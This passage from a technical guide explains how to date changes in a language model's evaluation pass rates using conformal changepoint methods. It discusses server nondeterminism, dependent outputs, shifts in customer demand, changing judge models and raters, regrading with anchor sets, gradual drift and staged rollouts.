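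Shuffling each prompt's column separately helps most soon after a change. Suppose two prompts always passed before an update and always fail after it, and the company has five nights of results since then. If the candidate date is one night too early, each prompt has one pass followed by five failures after it. When the company shuffles whole nights, the two passes stay together and have six possible positions, so the p-value is 1/6. When it shuffles the columns separately, there are 36 arrangements. Only the real one puts both passes first, so the p-value is 1/36 (about 0.028) and the 95 per cent set excludes the candidate. With whole nights, excluding it would take 19 nights of results after the change, however many such prompts the benchmark contained.

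The method fails if the prompts tend to pass or fail on the same nights. Suppose the log starts with six nights on the old version. Two prompts pass on five of them, and a server fault makes both fail on the other. Both always fail on the new version. The fault is equally likely to hit any of the six nights, so one time in six it hits the last, and the change seems to have come a night early. Shuffling each prompt's column separately then gives a p-value of 1/36, which excludes the true changepoint from the 95 per cent set. The set therefore misses the true changepoint about 17 per cent of the time. Shuffling whole nights gives the correct p-value of 1/6, which keeps the true changepoint in the set.

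The company can check for shared effects using an older part of the log, from before any suspected change. It repeatedly shuffles each column across that period and measures how much the nightly pass rate varies each time. If the pass rate varies more in the real log than in 95 per cent of the reshuffled logs, results from the same night probably share an effect, and the company should shuffle whole nights. This check can miss a small shared effect, so shuffling whole nights is the safer default when there are enough nights.

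### Shared servers

The provider's hardware is one possible source of shared effects. Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order of the arithmetic operations for each one. This can slightly change the result because computers round numbers as they go. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

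*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 distinct responses. With calculations that give the same result for every batch size, all the responses were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across several kinds of processor and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and largest between 0.2 and 0.8, so it mostly affects choices where no token is close to certain. These differences can add up, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test.

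If random variation of this kind affects each response independently, it only widens the confidence set and does not break exchangeability. But requests sent at the same time face similar server load, so their results may be related, and load probably follows the working day and week.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for such a pattern. Every three hours from August to October 2025, they sent the same physics problem ten times to a fixed version of GPT-4o, collecting 6,930 responses in total. The average score showed no long-term drift, but it had six significant rhythms, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together, these accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the three-hourly averages.

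This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study tested roughly 87 frequencies, each at the 5 per cent level, so about four would seem significant by chance. The published figures also imply that the three-hourly averages had a variance of about 0.0069. Averages of ten independent responses with the reported standard deviation of 0.26 would have a variance of 0.0068 by chance alone, so a rhythm could explain little of the variation. However, the study covered only one problem and one model, and other services may vary more.

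Precautions against these rhythms take little effort. If the company runs its tests at the same hour every night, a daily rhythm affects all nights equally. To allow for a weekly rhythm, it can shuffle Mondays only with Mondays, Tuesdays only with Tuesdays, and so on. This is valid if the nights are independent and each weekday keeps the same distribution within a regime. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data over whole weeks. The company could also use a week as the unit, but then it could date a change only to the nearest week.

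Agent tests, in which a model uses tools to complete a task in many steps, also depend on the machines that run the tools. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, five times as much memory raised the success rate by 1.54 percentage points. If a company relaxed its memory limit in mid-July, its log could contain a real changepoint with no change in the model. The company should therefore record these settings with each result. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure the effect.

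The steps of an agent run depend on one another, since an early wrong command can ruin everything that follows, so the natural observation is the whole run. A whole conversation is likewise one observation, because each answer becomes part of the next prompt.

### Keeping only distant outputs

Grouping works if the dependence stays within a night, a run or a conversation. It is less useful for a continuous stream of requests, where each output may depend on the few before it. For such logs, Hore and Ramdas offer a variant called CONCH-DEP. It assumes the log is m-dependent, meaning that outputs more than m places apart are independent.

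For each candidate t, CONCH-DEP keeps every (m + 1)th output, counting outwards from the candidate:

- on the left, outputs t, t − (m + 1), t − 2(m + 1), and so on;
- on the right, outputs t + 1, t + 1 + (m + 1), t + 1 + 2(m + 1), and so on.

It then runs the ordinary CONCH test for a change between outputs t and t + 1 on only the outputs it kept. If t is the true changepoint, the outputs kept on each side are independent of one another and share one distribution. The confidence set therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α for a log of any length. This guarantee requires that m is known, that the two sides are independent of each other, and that each side is stationary, meaning that neither the distribution of the outputs nor their dependence on their neighbours changes over time.

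CONCH-DEP uses only a small part of the data. With m = 3 and a log of 500 outputs, it tests candidate 200 using 50 outputs on the left and 75 on the right. By the rule of thumb, dating a fall from 90 to 78 per cent takes about 60 outputs on the early side. If CONCH-DEP keeps one output in four, the log needs about 240 outputs on that side to supply those 60, not counting any doubling.

Grouping is therefore better when the dependence has natural boundaries. If all 50 outputs of a night share the same server conditions, CONCH-DEP needs m = 49 and keeps about one output per night, whereas a nightly pass rate uses all 50. The company can also combine the two approaches. If a server problem sometimes lasts into the next night but never longer, the company can calculate nightly pass rates and apply CONCH-DEP to them with m = 1, which keeps every second night's rate.

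Hore and Ramdas tried CONCH-DEP on simulated logs of 500 outputs with a change after output 200. In the moving-average log, each output shares some of its random noise with the m outputs before it, so the guarantee applies. In the autoregressive log, each output carries over half of the previous output's deviation from the mean. The table gives the range of positions within which each set lies:

| Type of log | Exact distributions | Fitted distributions |
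|---|---|---|
| Moving average, correct m | 169 to 227 | 180 to 215 |
| Autoregressive, m = 3 | 160 to 220 | 180 to 220 |

The guarantee does not cover the autoregressive log, because the dependence between outputs weakens with distance but never disappears. Outputs four places apart still have a correlation of about 0.5⁴, or 0.06. The first output after the change also depends on the last one before it, so the two sides are not independent. All four ranges contain the true changepoint, but each comes from a single log, and one log is not enough to estimate coverage.

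A larger m improves the approximation but widens the confidence set. With m = 6, the correlation between neighbouring kept outputs falls below 1 per cent, but the test uses only a seventh of the log. The user should choose m using separate data, as with a classifier.

### Live traffic

Grades on real requests depend on both what customers ask and how the model answers. If a product launch on 10 July brings in many new users who ask vague questions, the pass rate may fall even though the model has not changed. If the prompts are exchangeable within each period, before and after the launch, the confidence set has its usual coverage, but it dates the change in demand. If the questions get steadily vaguer over the summer, the outputs are not exchangeable at all.

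The company can check whether the prompts changed by running CONCH on them alone. The score can come from a classifier trained on other data to separate old prompts from recent ones. If the confidence set for the prompts runs from 8 to 14 July and the set for the grades from 3 to 19 July, the launch could explain both. If "no change" stays in the set for the prompts, demand may have been stable, or the log may have been too short to show a small shift. The company should use only the first message of each conversation, because a worse model makes customers rephrase their questions, which can change the later messages.

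A fixed probe set is a stronger check. The company sends the same prompts every night alongside the live traffic and treats each night as one observation. Customers cannot change these prompts, so a shift in demand cannot explain a fall in the probe scores. If the probe scores stay level while the live pass rate falls, a shift in demand is the more likely cause, though the model may have become worse at a kind of request that the probe set lacks.

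*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that adjusts for changing inputs. It uses conformal p-values like those in the post-alarm methods, but gives more weight to past observations whose inputs resemble current ones. A classifier estimates the weights from the inputs, and a second monitor tracks only the inputs and starts the adjustment when they change. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for the adjustment to work, although the relation may have changed as well.

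In a test on medical spending data, the mix of patients changed after the 500th of 3,000 observations, but the prediction intervals remained reliable. Only the standard monitor raised unnecessary alarms. When the relation between patients and spending changed, the weighted monitor raised an alarm after 116 observations on average, compared with 115 for the standard one. The tests used tables and small images, and weights for free-text prompts would be harder to estimate. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their main theorem, which now requires that each new observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. Their method detects changes and suggests a cause, but it does not give a confidence set for the date of the change.

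Similar weights could adjust CONCH itself. Suppose 20 per cent of questions were vague in the first week of July and 50 per cent in the second, and a small log contains one question from each week, one clear and one vague. The clear question comes first with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the vague one with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A fair reshuffle should therefore put the clear question first four times out of five instead of half the time.

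Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, use this idea to compare two samples. Their test picks each reshuffle with a probability that reflects how much more common each kind of observation is in the second sample than in the first. They prove that the p-value is valid for samples of any size if these ratios are known. If the ratios are estimated, the test can reject a true hypothesis too often, and the excess depends on the estimation error. By the same reasoning, weighting the split permutations correctly would preserve CONCH's coverage while demand changes within a regime. This extension is derived from the two methods, and it requires the model to answer any given prompt the same way throughout the regime.

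If the company can sort its prompts into types, it can avoid estimating weights by shuffling grades only between prompts of the same type, separately on each side of the candidate. A grade for an invoice question is then swapped only with grades for other invoice questions. If the outputs are independent, a rise in the share of invoice questions doesn't invalidate the confidence set, because the reshuffles never change the mix of types on any night. The method fails if the invoice questions themselves get harder, so each type must be narrow enough that its difficulty stays constant. However, very narrow types leave few grades to swap, which makes the set wide.

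## When the grader changes

A grade depends on the prompt, the response and the grader, but the localizer uses only the grade. Its guarantee therefore applies to the date the grades changed, whatever caused the change.

Suppose the company's product also turns each query result into a short written summary, and a second model, the judge, passes or fails each summary. On 10 July the judge's provider releases a version that fails 13 per cent of the summaries the old one would have passed. The recorded pass rate falls from 90 to 78 per cent, although the summaries are as good as before. A 95 per cent set computed from these grades will contain the date of the judge's update at least 95 per cent of the time. The set is valid, but the change it locates is in the judge, and the company may roll back a model that was working.

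If the summaries had also got worse on 2 July, the log would contain two changes. Neither date would then split the log into two exchangeable stretches, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to either date.

### Code, models and people as graders

Exact-match code compares an answer with a stored one. It changes when someone edits it or something it depends on, so the change is usually sudden. If an engineer loads new records into the test database on 8 July and forgets to update the expected results, correct queries start to fail that night. The change can also be gradual, for example if the database keeps growing and more and more correct queries exceed the time limit.

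The code that extracts an answer from a longer response can also distort grades. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judge models debated which of two answers was better. When the program could not read a first verdict, it recorded answer A, and when it could not read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points after the debates. But the program stored neither the raw responses nor a record of the failures, so nobody could tell how much of the rise came from the debates.

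A judge model changes suddenly when its provider releases a new version or when someone edits the rubric, the written instructions for scoring.

Human raters can change between sessions. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, had two people label passages as annoying or not. One of them labelled 5.6 per cent of the passages from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, which came on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a localizer run on these labels would probably have placed the change between the two sessions.

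*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a slower change. Over seven batches, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, mainly for two of the three raters, while agreement between raters fell. Longer runs may mean the raters had stopped thinking about each item. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labelled 200 small images in one sitting. One was nearly perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered. Another changed abruptly. The researchers picked these people because they drifted, so we cannot tell from these examples how common drift is.

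### How far judge scores move between versions

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve hosted models score the same 977 Portuguese school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The panel included five pairs of older and newer versions:

| Old judge to new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
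| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1 per cent of the scale on average, while the judges were spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so part of each change may come from the servers rather than the model.

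In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) removed most of that doubt by running fixed copies of three openly available judges on the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but the difference on a larger pool of proposals could have been due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific comment on each one, so someone reading the comments might not have noticed the repeated score.

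The same study also compared two hosted judges, and GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the pool. If the scores were roughly normal, the rule of thumb would give a set of about 45 outputs after doubling, which is less than one night of the company's tests. A change of judge can therefore produce a much narrower and more convincing set than the real fall from 90 to 78 per cent would.

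Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax models as judges on four collections of human judgments. No release differed significantly from the one before it in how often it agreed with people. But two judges can agree with people equally often while passing different answers, so a new release could still change the results.

These studies compared versions with different names. The version behind a name may also change without notice, because some of the names that Sunkavalli used can be redirected. Every judge scored the same twelve essays at the start of data collection, partway through and at the end, so that such a change could be detected. These checks found no silent change in the judges of the Portuguese essays, but one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped accepting requests partway through the study. The risk of silent updates is clear, but how often they happen is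 less well documented.

### Failures that set off no alarm

A change of judge can also hide a real decline in the model's performance. If a more lenient judge replaces the old one in the same week that the model gets worse, the pass rate may stay level, and the company will have no reason to run a localizer.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, uses that title for any case where a system is failing, its measurements look normal and no other signal reveals the problem. The paper sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes and applies them to 36 publicly documented incidents. An incident counts as silent if no alert fired and people found it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint:

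| Class | What fails | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | Outputs change without a visible update | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | Servers and other supporting services | 4 | 0 |
| Integration | Prompts, document retrieval or tool calls | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | The tests and monitors themselves | 5 | 5 |
| Safety and compliance | Outputs break a law or policy | 13 | 8 |
| Operational | Alerts, instructions for staff or escalation | 0 | – |

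The evaluation class has four sub-classes: a score that no longer tracks quality, test questions that overlap with production traffic, test questions unlike those of real users, and a single accuracy figure that hides a problem visible only across many outputs. A changed judge fits the class but does not exactly fit any of the four sub-classes.

The median evaluation failure took 720 hours (30 days) to detect, but that figure is based on only five incidents. All five were silent, which is largely expected because Bajaj defines this class as failures of the measurements that should have revealed the problem.

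Bajaj also distinguishes structural blindness, where no available signal could reveal the failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has set it up. Failing to notice a change in the judge is usually incidental blindness, because regrading some old responses would reveal it.

### What steady grader error costs

A grader can make many mistakes without invalidating the confidence set. For example, a grader might pass a correct answer with probability 0.9 (its sensitivity) and fail an incorrect one with probability 0.9 (its specificity). If these rates never change and the mistakes are independent, the grader adds the same kind of noise to every output. Outputs that were exchangeable before grading are still exchangeable afterwards, so coverage is unaffected.

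The set does get wider, because the errors shrink the visible change. If the true pass rate is p, then

recorded pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

With both rates at 0.9, a true fall from 60 to 40 per cent appears as a fall from 58 to 42. The divergence per output drops from 0.081 to 0.052, so the set grows to about 1.6 times its width. The cost is higher when the model is usually right:

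| True fall | Recorded fall | Width with a perfect grader | Width with this grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 per cent | 58 to 42 per cent | 150 outputs | 230 outputs |
| 90 to 78 per cent | 82 to 72 per cent | 220 outputs | 450 outputs |
| 95 to 90 per cent | 86 to 82 per cent | 650 outputs | 2,000 outputs |

The widths come from the rule of thumb and include the doubling.

For a good model, a grader widens the confidence set mostly by failing correct answers. In the last row, a grader that wrongly fails one correct answer in ten but makes no other mistakes gives a width of about 1,640 outputs. If it instead wrongly passes one incorrect answer in ten, the width is about 730. At a pass rate of 95 per cent, there are few incorrect answers to pass by mistake, but the false failures outnumber the real ones. A company with a reliable model should therefore start by checking the failures.

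Running the same judge again does not remove this kind of error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had one model classify 600 replies twice, and the labels matched 98.5 per cent of the time. But in a separate test on medical advice, the same classifier detected only 77 per cent of the answers known to be harmful.

### Grading the whole log again

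If the company has stored the responses, it can take the change of grader out of the log:

1. Choose one grader and freeze it. For a judge model, this means fixing the version, rubric, prompt, settings and answer-reading code. A downloaded model is safer than a hosted one, because no provider can update it.
2. Test it on some responses that people have already labelled good or bad. A judge like Mistral Small 3.2, which gives nearly everything the same score, is no use for dating a change.
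3. Remove dates and version names from the stored responses.
4. Put the whole log in one random order and grade it in that order.
5. Return the new grades to their original dates and run CONCH on them.

The random order protects against a grader that changes during the regrading. Suppose a human rater becomes stricter over an afternoon. If the rater starts with June and ends with August, the later responses get lower grades and the model seems to have got worse. In random order, each response is equally likely to come up at any point in the afternoon, so the growing strictness affects old and new responses alike.

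Coverage holds exactly in this case, by an argument that extends the proof of Hore and Ramdas. If two responses from the same regime swap dates but keep their places in the grading queue, the new arrangement is as likely as the real one and produces the same grades with the two dates exchanged. This remains true if the rater gets tired, or if a very good response makes the next one look worse. It requires only that the responses are exchangeable and that the rater cannot tell when they were written. If the company ran a fixed benchmark each night, CONCH should still shuffle whole nights, for the reasons that apply to prompts.

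Regrading with a model is usually cheap. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for 110,571 calls. At that rate, regrading a log of 3,000 outputs would cost roughly $12, although longer responses or a more expensive judge would raise the price.

The company should keep the original grades as well. If they show a sharp change in mid-July and the new grades show none, the old grader probably caused it. To make that comparison useful, each line of the log needs a record of how its grade came about:

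- the exact version of the judge, or the identity of the human rater;
- the rubric, the judge's prompt and its settings;
- the version of the harness, the software that sends the prompts and records the results;
- the judge's full reply, whether the program could read it, and what it recorded if not;
- the time of grading, which may differ from the time of the response.

Zhang and Yang used records like these to explain the Mistral result. All 252 replies they checked had parsed correctly, so the identical scores came from the judge, not the software around it.

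### Anchor sets

Regrading happens after the fact, while an anchor set provides a running check on the grader. An anchor set consists of stored responses that the current grader scores again at each date. Since the responses never change, only the grader or its software can cause a lasting change in their scores.

The company should run the localizer on the anchor scores separately, with each night as one observation.

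A small example shows how to read the two results together. From 1 to 20 July, the judge grades one new summary and one anchor a night. The new summaries pass ten times and then fail ten times, as in the first July log. The anchor passes twelve times and then fails eight times. The same test gives these sets:

| Log | Results | 95 per cent set for ξ |
|---|---|---|
| New summaries | 10 passes, then 10 failures | 9, 10, 11 |
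| Anchor | 12 passes, then 8 failures | 11, 12, 13 |

For the anchor, candidate 11 leaves one pass and eight failures on the right, so its p-value is 1/9. Candidate 13 has a p-value of 1/13. Candidates 10 and 14 have p-values of 1/45 and 1/91, so they are excluded from the confidence set.

The anchor log shows that the judge changed, because only one of 125,970 possible orders puts all eight failures last. It does not show that the judge caused the fall in the new summaries. If the judge did cause it, both logs would have the same changepoint, and both sets would contain it with probability at least 90 per cent. The sets share candidate 11, so the judge alone could explain both logs. But the product could also have got worse on 11 July and the judge become stricter two days later. To tell which happened, the company can grade all twenty new summaries again with one judge. If the last ten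 still fail, the summaries got worse.

Sets that do not overlap are more informative. Suppose the anchor had passed sixteen times and failed four, which gives the set 14 to 17. A change of judge could not then explain a fall that began by 12 July, except with a probability of at most 10 per cent. To date the earlier change, the company can use only the summaries up to 14 July, the earliest candidate in the anchor's set. This shorter log has ten passes and four failures, and its 95 per cent set is 8 to 11. If the anchor scores are independent of the other grades, the probability that at least one of the two sets omits the true date of its change is at most 10 per cent.

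A real anchor set needs more than one response. In Sunkavalli's simulations, scoring 20 essays with both judges detected four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100. The anchors should also resemble the responses in the log. On Zhang and Yang's anchors, Gemma 4 looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 on the larger pool. For GPT-5.5, the anchors gave too small a difference, 0.45 instead of 0.73.

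*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors in an automatic monitor. It runs two betting-based tests, one for a fall in the product's scores and one for a change in the gap between the judge's scores and human labels on the anchors. If the anchor alarm comes first, or soon enough after the product alarm, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise, a product alarm gives the verdict "system".

Li tested two changes to the judge. Replacing one Gemini model with another moved average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the same judge but giving it stricter instructions lowered one average by 0.23. In the test with stricter instructions, using 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five outputs, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs on one collection and in all 120 on the other.

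If the anchor monitor is too slow, the rule can attribute a change of judge to the system. In simulations with only 50 anchors and one check for every twenty outputs, changing only the judge set off the product alarm long before the anchor alarm, and the verdict was "system" in 48 of 60 runs. The rule also returns "judge" when both the judge and the product have changed, so that verdict is a reason to regrade the log and keep looking for a change in the product.

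### What regrading cannot repair

If the company stored only pass/fail results, it has no responses to regrade, but it can still use a stretch of the log in which the recorded judge version and rubric stayed the same. Storing only the failed responses is not much better, because regrading them could turn some failures into passes but could never find a bad response that the old grader had passed.

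When a judge is retired, the company can still grade the whole log with any one frozen judge, but it can no longer add comparable grades to its old series or find out how the old judge would have scored a new response. Adjusting the old scores with a formula only partly makes up for this. Sunkavalli used 100 anchor essays to correct for the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which cut the average error from 133 points to almost nothing. Individual scores are harder to translate. Zhang and Yang found that a straight-line conversion between judge versions removed less than 8 per cent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could fit both.

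A frozen judge may also favour the style of one model version. Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 80 to 70 per cent after an update, and the judge passes every correct answer. It also passes 10 per cent of the old version's wrong answers and 40 per cent of the new version's, because the new ones are more polished. The recorded pass rate is then 82 per cent both before and after the update. The confidence set keeps its coverage, but it will usually include nearly the whole log.

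Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the change falls within the judge's blind spots. The change here does, and freezing the judge does not remove the blind spot. Length is one plausible cause. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and found a bias rate of 55 per cent for the smallest judge and about 13 per cent for the MiniMax judges, so an update that makes a model wordier could raise its grades.

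To check for this, the company can have people label a random sample of responses from well before and well after the suspected change, without telling them which is which. If the judge's error rates differ between the two groups, its pass rates do not measure the change in quality. The company can also run CONCH on the text of the responses, which needs no grader, to date any change in how the model writes. People would still have to decide whether the answers got worse.

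## Gradual drift, staged rollouts and several changes

Every hypothesis that CONCH tests assumes a single sharp change. If the pass rate declines over several weeks, or falls and later recovers, all of these hypotheses are false. The coverage guarantee then no longer applies, because it only limits how often the test rejects a true hypothesis. The algorithm still returns a set, which may be empty, wide, or narrow and misleading.

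### Empty sets and misleading ones

Suppose a nightly check passes five times, fails five times while a server is faulty, and passes five times after the repair. The plausibility score can be the number of switches between pass and failure on each side of t, excluding any switch across t itself. A low count means that identical grades are grouped together, which suggests that one side still contains a change.

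| Candidate t | Switches in the real order | Arrangements with no more switches | All arrangements | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 2,002 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 1,287 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 792 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 2 | 11 | 462 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 756 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 1,176 | 0.003 |

Candidates 8 to 14 mirror these, so the 95 per cent set is empty. If the log had a single sharp change, the set would exclude it at most 5 per cent of the time, and an empty set always excludes it. An empty set is therefore evidence against the single-change model at the 5 per cent level, but it does not show whether drift, a second change or dependence between nights is the cause.

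The check needs a score that can reject every candidate. The likelihood score can't, because the best-fitting split always has a p-value of 1. On this log, with fitted pass rates, splits 5 and 10 tie for the best fit, so both stay in the set. Both are real dates of change, but neither divides the log into two stable stretches. A team can run the switch count first, then the likelihood score. If it reports a date only when the switch count's set is not empty, the miss rate under the single-change model rises from 5 per cent to at most 5.3 per cent (0.05/0.95).

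A narrow set is not evidence of a single abrupt change, because steady drift can produce one too. If the pass rate falls steadily from 90 to 70 per cent over the whole log, the average before any split is 10 points higher than the average after it, wherever the split lies. The middle split fits best because two equal halves measure that difference most precisely. With 50 outputs on each of 60 nights, the rule-of-thumb threshold gives a set of roughly nights 19 to 41. With 200 a night, the set shrinks to about nights 25 to 35, although the pass rate fell no faster then than at any other time.

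Shortening the log can reveal this. Without the last 20 nights, the middle of the log moves from night 30 to night 20, whereas a sharp change on night 30 would stay there. The comparison has no formal guarantee but takes only a few minutes.

Surviving candidates don't confirm the model either. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change that leaves conformal p-values evenly spread, even though the user knows the distribution before the change exactly. MCP and the post-alarm methods use this kind of p-value.

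### Changes that are almost sharp

A change that takes an hour is not perfectly sharp, but it should degrade CONCH only slightly. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), makes this precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two joint distributions of the log, P and Q, assign to any one event.

Let P be the true distribution, and let Q be any distribution with a sharp change at t, exchangeable on each side and with independent sides. Under Q, CONCH excludes t with probability at most α. "CONCH excludes t" is an event, so its probability under P can be higher by at most the distance:

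P(t is not in C) ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

The closest Q gives the best limit.

Suppose the pass rate slides evenly from 90 to 80 per cent over 20 outputs, with long stable stretches before and after, and let Q replace the slide with a sharp fall at its midpoint. The true distribution and Q differ most near the midpoint, where the true pass rate is about 85 per cent but the rate under Q is 90 or 80. For independent outputs the Kullback-Leibler divergences add up, here to 0.072. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that total, √0.036, or about 0.19.

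| Length of the slide | Total divergence | Extra chance of a miss, at most | Miss rate of a 95 per cent set, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 outputs | 0.036 | 0.13 | 18% |
| 20 outputs | 0.072 | 0.19 | 24% |
| 50 outputs | 0.18 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 200 outputs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 65% |

At 50 outputs a night, the first two slides fit within a single night. The last takes four nights, and its limit is nearly useless. Pinsker's inequality explains only part of this, because a normal approximation still puts the distance for 200 outputs at about 0.45, compared with about 0.15 for 20 outputs.

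The true miss rates are probably much lower, because the limit must hold for every event, including events that have nothing to do with CONCH. By the rule of thumb, the set for a sharp fall from 90 to 80 per cent extends about 80 outputs before the change and 70 after it, so a slide of 20 outputs fits well inside it. A company can check this by simulating logs with a slide and counting how often CONCH excludes the middle of the slide, though the result holds only for the slides it simulates.

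### Published bounds for data that are not exchangeable

Work on conformal prediction, which builds an interval for a new observation, relies on the same kind of bound. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances, so users can give less weight to observations that may differ a lot from the new one. A proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the fact that replacing the data with scores cannot increase the total variation distance.

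*Permutation tests of non-exchangeable null models* (2018) adapts permutation tests, which reshuffle the data, to a known distribution that is not exchangeable. If the user knows that distribution only approximately, the test's bias changes by at most the L¹ distance between the approximate and true densities, which is twice the total variation distance. A company that knew roughly what shape a gradual drift takes could in principle account for it in the test.

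In practice these bounds are often too loose to use. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without the densities. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) checked its proved upper bound numerically and found it was at least 1, and therefore uninformative, in 92 to 100 per cent of steps.

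*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gets tighter bounds on lost coverage by replacing total variation distance with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which only compares the probabilities of falling below a given level. In one of its examples, the total variation bound tends to 2, which gives no coverage guarantee, while the new bound still yields an interval with 90 per cent coverage in the limit. The same substitution would work for CONCH, because it excludes t when a single number, the p-value, is at or below α. Someone would first have to work out how that p-value behaves under drift.

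The coverage proof does not apply if outputs may move only short distances, even though neighbours have almost the same pass rate during a slide. If the limit is ten places, for example, two allowed reshuffles in a row can move an output twenty places. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) examines a comparable restriction in tests of treatment effects, where analysts use only reshuffles that balance the treated and untreated groups. Such tests can reject true hypotheses far too often, but in that setting the paper limits the inflation to a factor of about 2.

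Shuffling within fixed blocks of, say, 50 outputs on each side of t avoids the problem, because doing two such shuffles in a row always gives another shuffle of the same kind. Only the drift within a block then matters. The test loses power, however, because it can detect a wrong candidate only if the true change falls inside a block, and then only from the outputs in that block.

### Staged rollouts

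In a staged rollout, a provider might send 10 per cent of requests to the new version on the first night, 50 per cent on the second and all of them from the third. If it picks the requests at random, each output comes from a mixture of the two versions. With a share w on the new version, and pass rates of 90 and 78 per cent,

pass rate = 0.90 − 0.12w

The rate in the log then goes from 90 to 88.8, 84 and 78 per cent, in three changes instead of one. The nearest log with a single sharp change treats the night at 88.8 per cent as old behaviour and the night at 84 per cent as new. At 50 outputs a night, Pinsker's inequality shows only that the extra chance of missing that change is at most 0.55.

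Providers can also assign whole accounts to a version. The company's test account then switches versions on a single night, so its log has a sharp change and the single-change model holds. Another customer may correctly find a different date.

Recording which version served each request removes much of the difficulty. The log then shows directly when the first response from the new version arrived. It also makes a small rollout far easier to see in the grades. The next table gives the average number of outputs needed to reach the rule of thumb's threshold, ln 20, if the company knows both pass rates:

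| Share on the new version | Overall pass rate | Outputs without labels | Outputs with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.4% | 15,200 | 970 |
| 10% | 88.8% | 3,900 | 480 |
| 50% | 84% | 170 | 97 |
| 100% | 78% | 48 | 48 |

When the new version's share of outputs is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed if they aren't labelled by version, but only doubles the number if they are, because each response from the new version still shows the full 12-point difference.

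The company can also compare the two versions on the same nights, so that an overloaded server or a hard batch of questions affects both. If the provider randomly assigns requests to versions, shuffling the version labels within each night gives a valid test of whether the versions differ.

Version labels also help date other changes made during the rollout. If the company edits its system prompt on the second night, CONCH can date the effect by swapping grades only between responses from the same version, as it can with prompts of the same type. The growing share of the new version then doesn't invalidate the result, provided that the outputs are independent and each version behaves consistently on each side of the edit. None of this works if the provider changes the system behind a label but keeps the label the same.

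### A stable period followed by drift

Suppose the model is stable until output T and then gets steadily worse. Saha and Ramdas compute two one-sided sets after an alarm. The upper one stays valid because it relies only on the outputs before T, so its largest candidate, U, still limits how late the drift could have begun. If the drift is slow, U may come long after T, because the first drifting outputs look much like the old ones.

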